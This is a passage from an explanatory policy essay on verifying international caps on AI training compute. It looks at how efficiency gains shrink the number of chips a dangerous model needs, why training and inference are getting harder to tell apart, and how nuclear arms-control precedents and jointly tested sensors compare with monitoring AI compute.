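Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency was improving about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Computing power also became about 1.3 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by about three quarters a year. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up further if AI automates more of the research.

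If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips when an agreement began, it would need about 11,000 after two years at the 2024 rate and 3,700 after three. By then the training run could fit in a data centre too small for satellites to spot reliably. The two governments could lower the cap, but inspectors would then have to watch many more companies and buildings. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so inspectors could not safely ignore small data centres.

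A cap on training also has no direct effect on the computing power used to run finished models. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in late 2025 that running models would take up about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, compared with one third in 2023. Training and use are also becoming harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time attempting problems, which looks much like ordinary use. Cankaya thinks totals for training, or the proportion of chips used for it, would reveal too little. He wants a record of each piece of work that inspectors could sample later, though this would mean capturing far more sensitive data.

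Large data centres would still matter as AI became more efficient, because a developer with more chips could use the same improvements to build an even better model. Monitoring the largest sites would therefore continue to cover the most advanced AI. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep a particular ability out of reach forever, but see it as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others acquire them. A limit might therefore be most credible if it lasted only a few years. As forbidden projects became smaller, inspectors would have to rely more on informants, journalists and public records, and regime type would matter more again.

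### Does verification replace trust?

People who think verification can replace trust often compare chips with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. The LessWrong essay *If you can't trust then verify* argues that tracking one scarce resource covers most of the risk in both cases, and that enemies could therefore make enforceable agreements about AI. The INF Treaty gives this view some support, since the United States did not have to take the Soviet Union's word that it had destroyed its missiles.

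Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more sceptical. They argue that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but researchers have no comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to an agreement that bans "dangerous" models or requires human control of military decisions. It is weaker against a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But such a cap would be useful only to the extent that computing power tracks how dangerous a system is.

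Verification also requires trust in new things, such as the makers of the sensors and the completeness of the list of data centres. Some of these are easier to manage than a rival's intentions. Cankaya's plan, for example, would run each check on three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and compare the results. But no such arrangement could show that a government had declared all its chips or would let the inspectors stay.

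Rivals can test monitoring equipment together before they rely on it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two governments agreed on stronger verification. American and Chinese engineers could begin similarly, by testing sensors on a few racks of chips running nothing secret.
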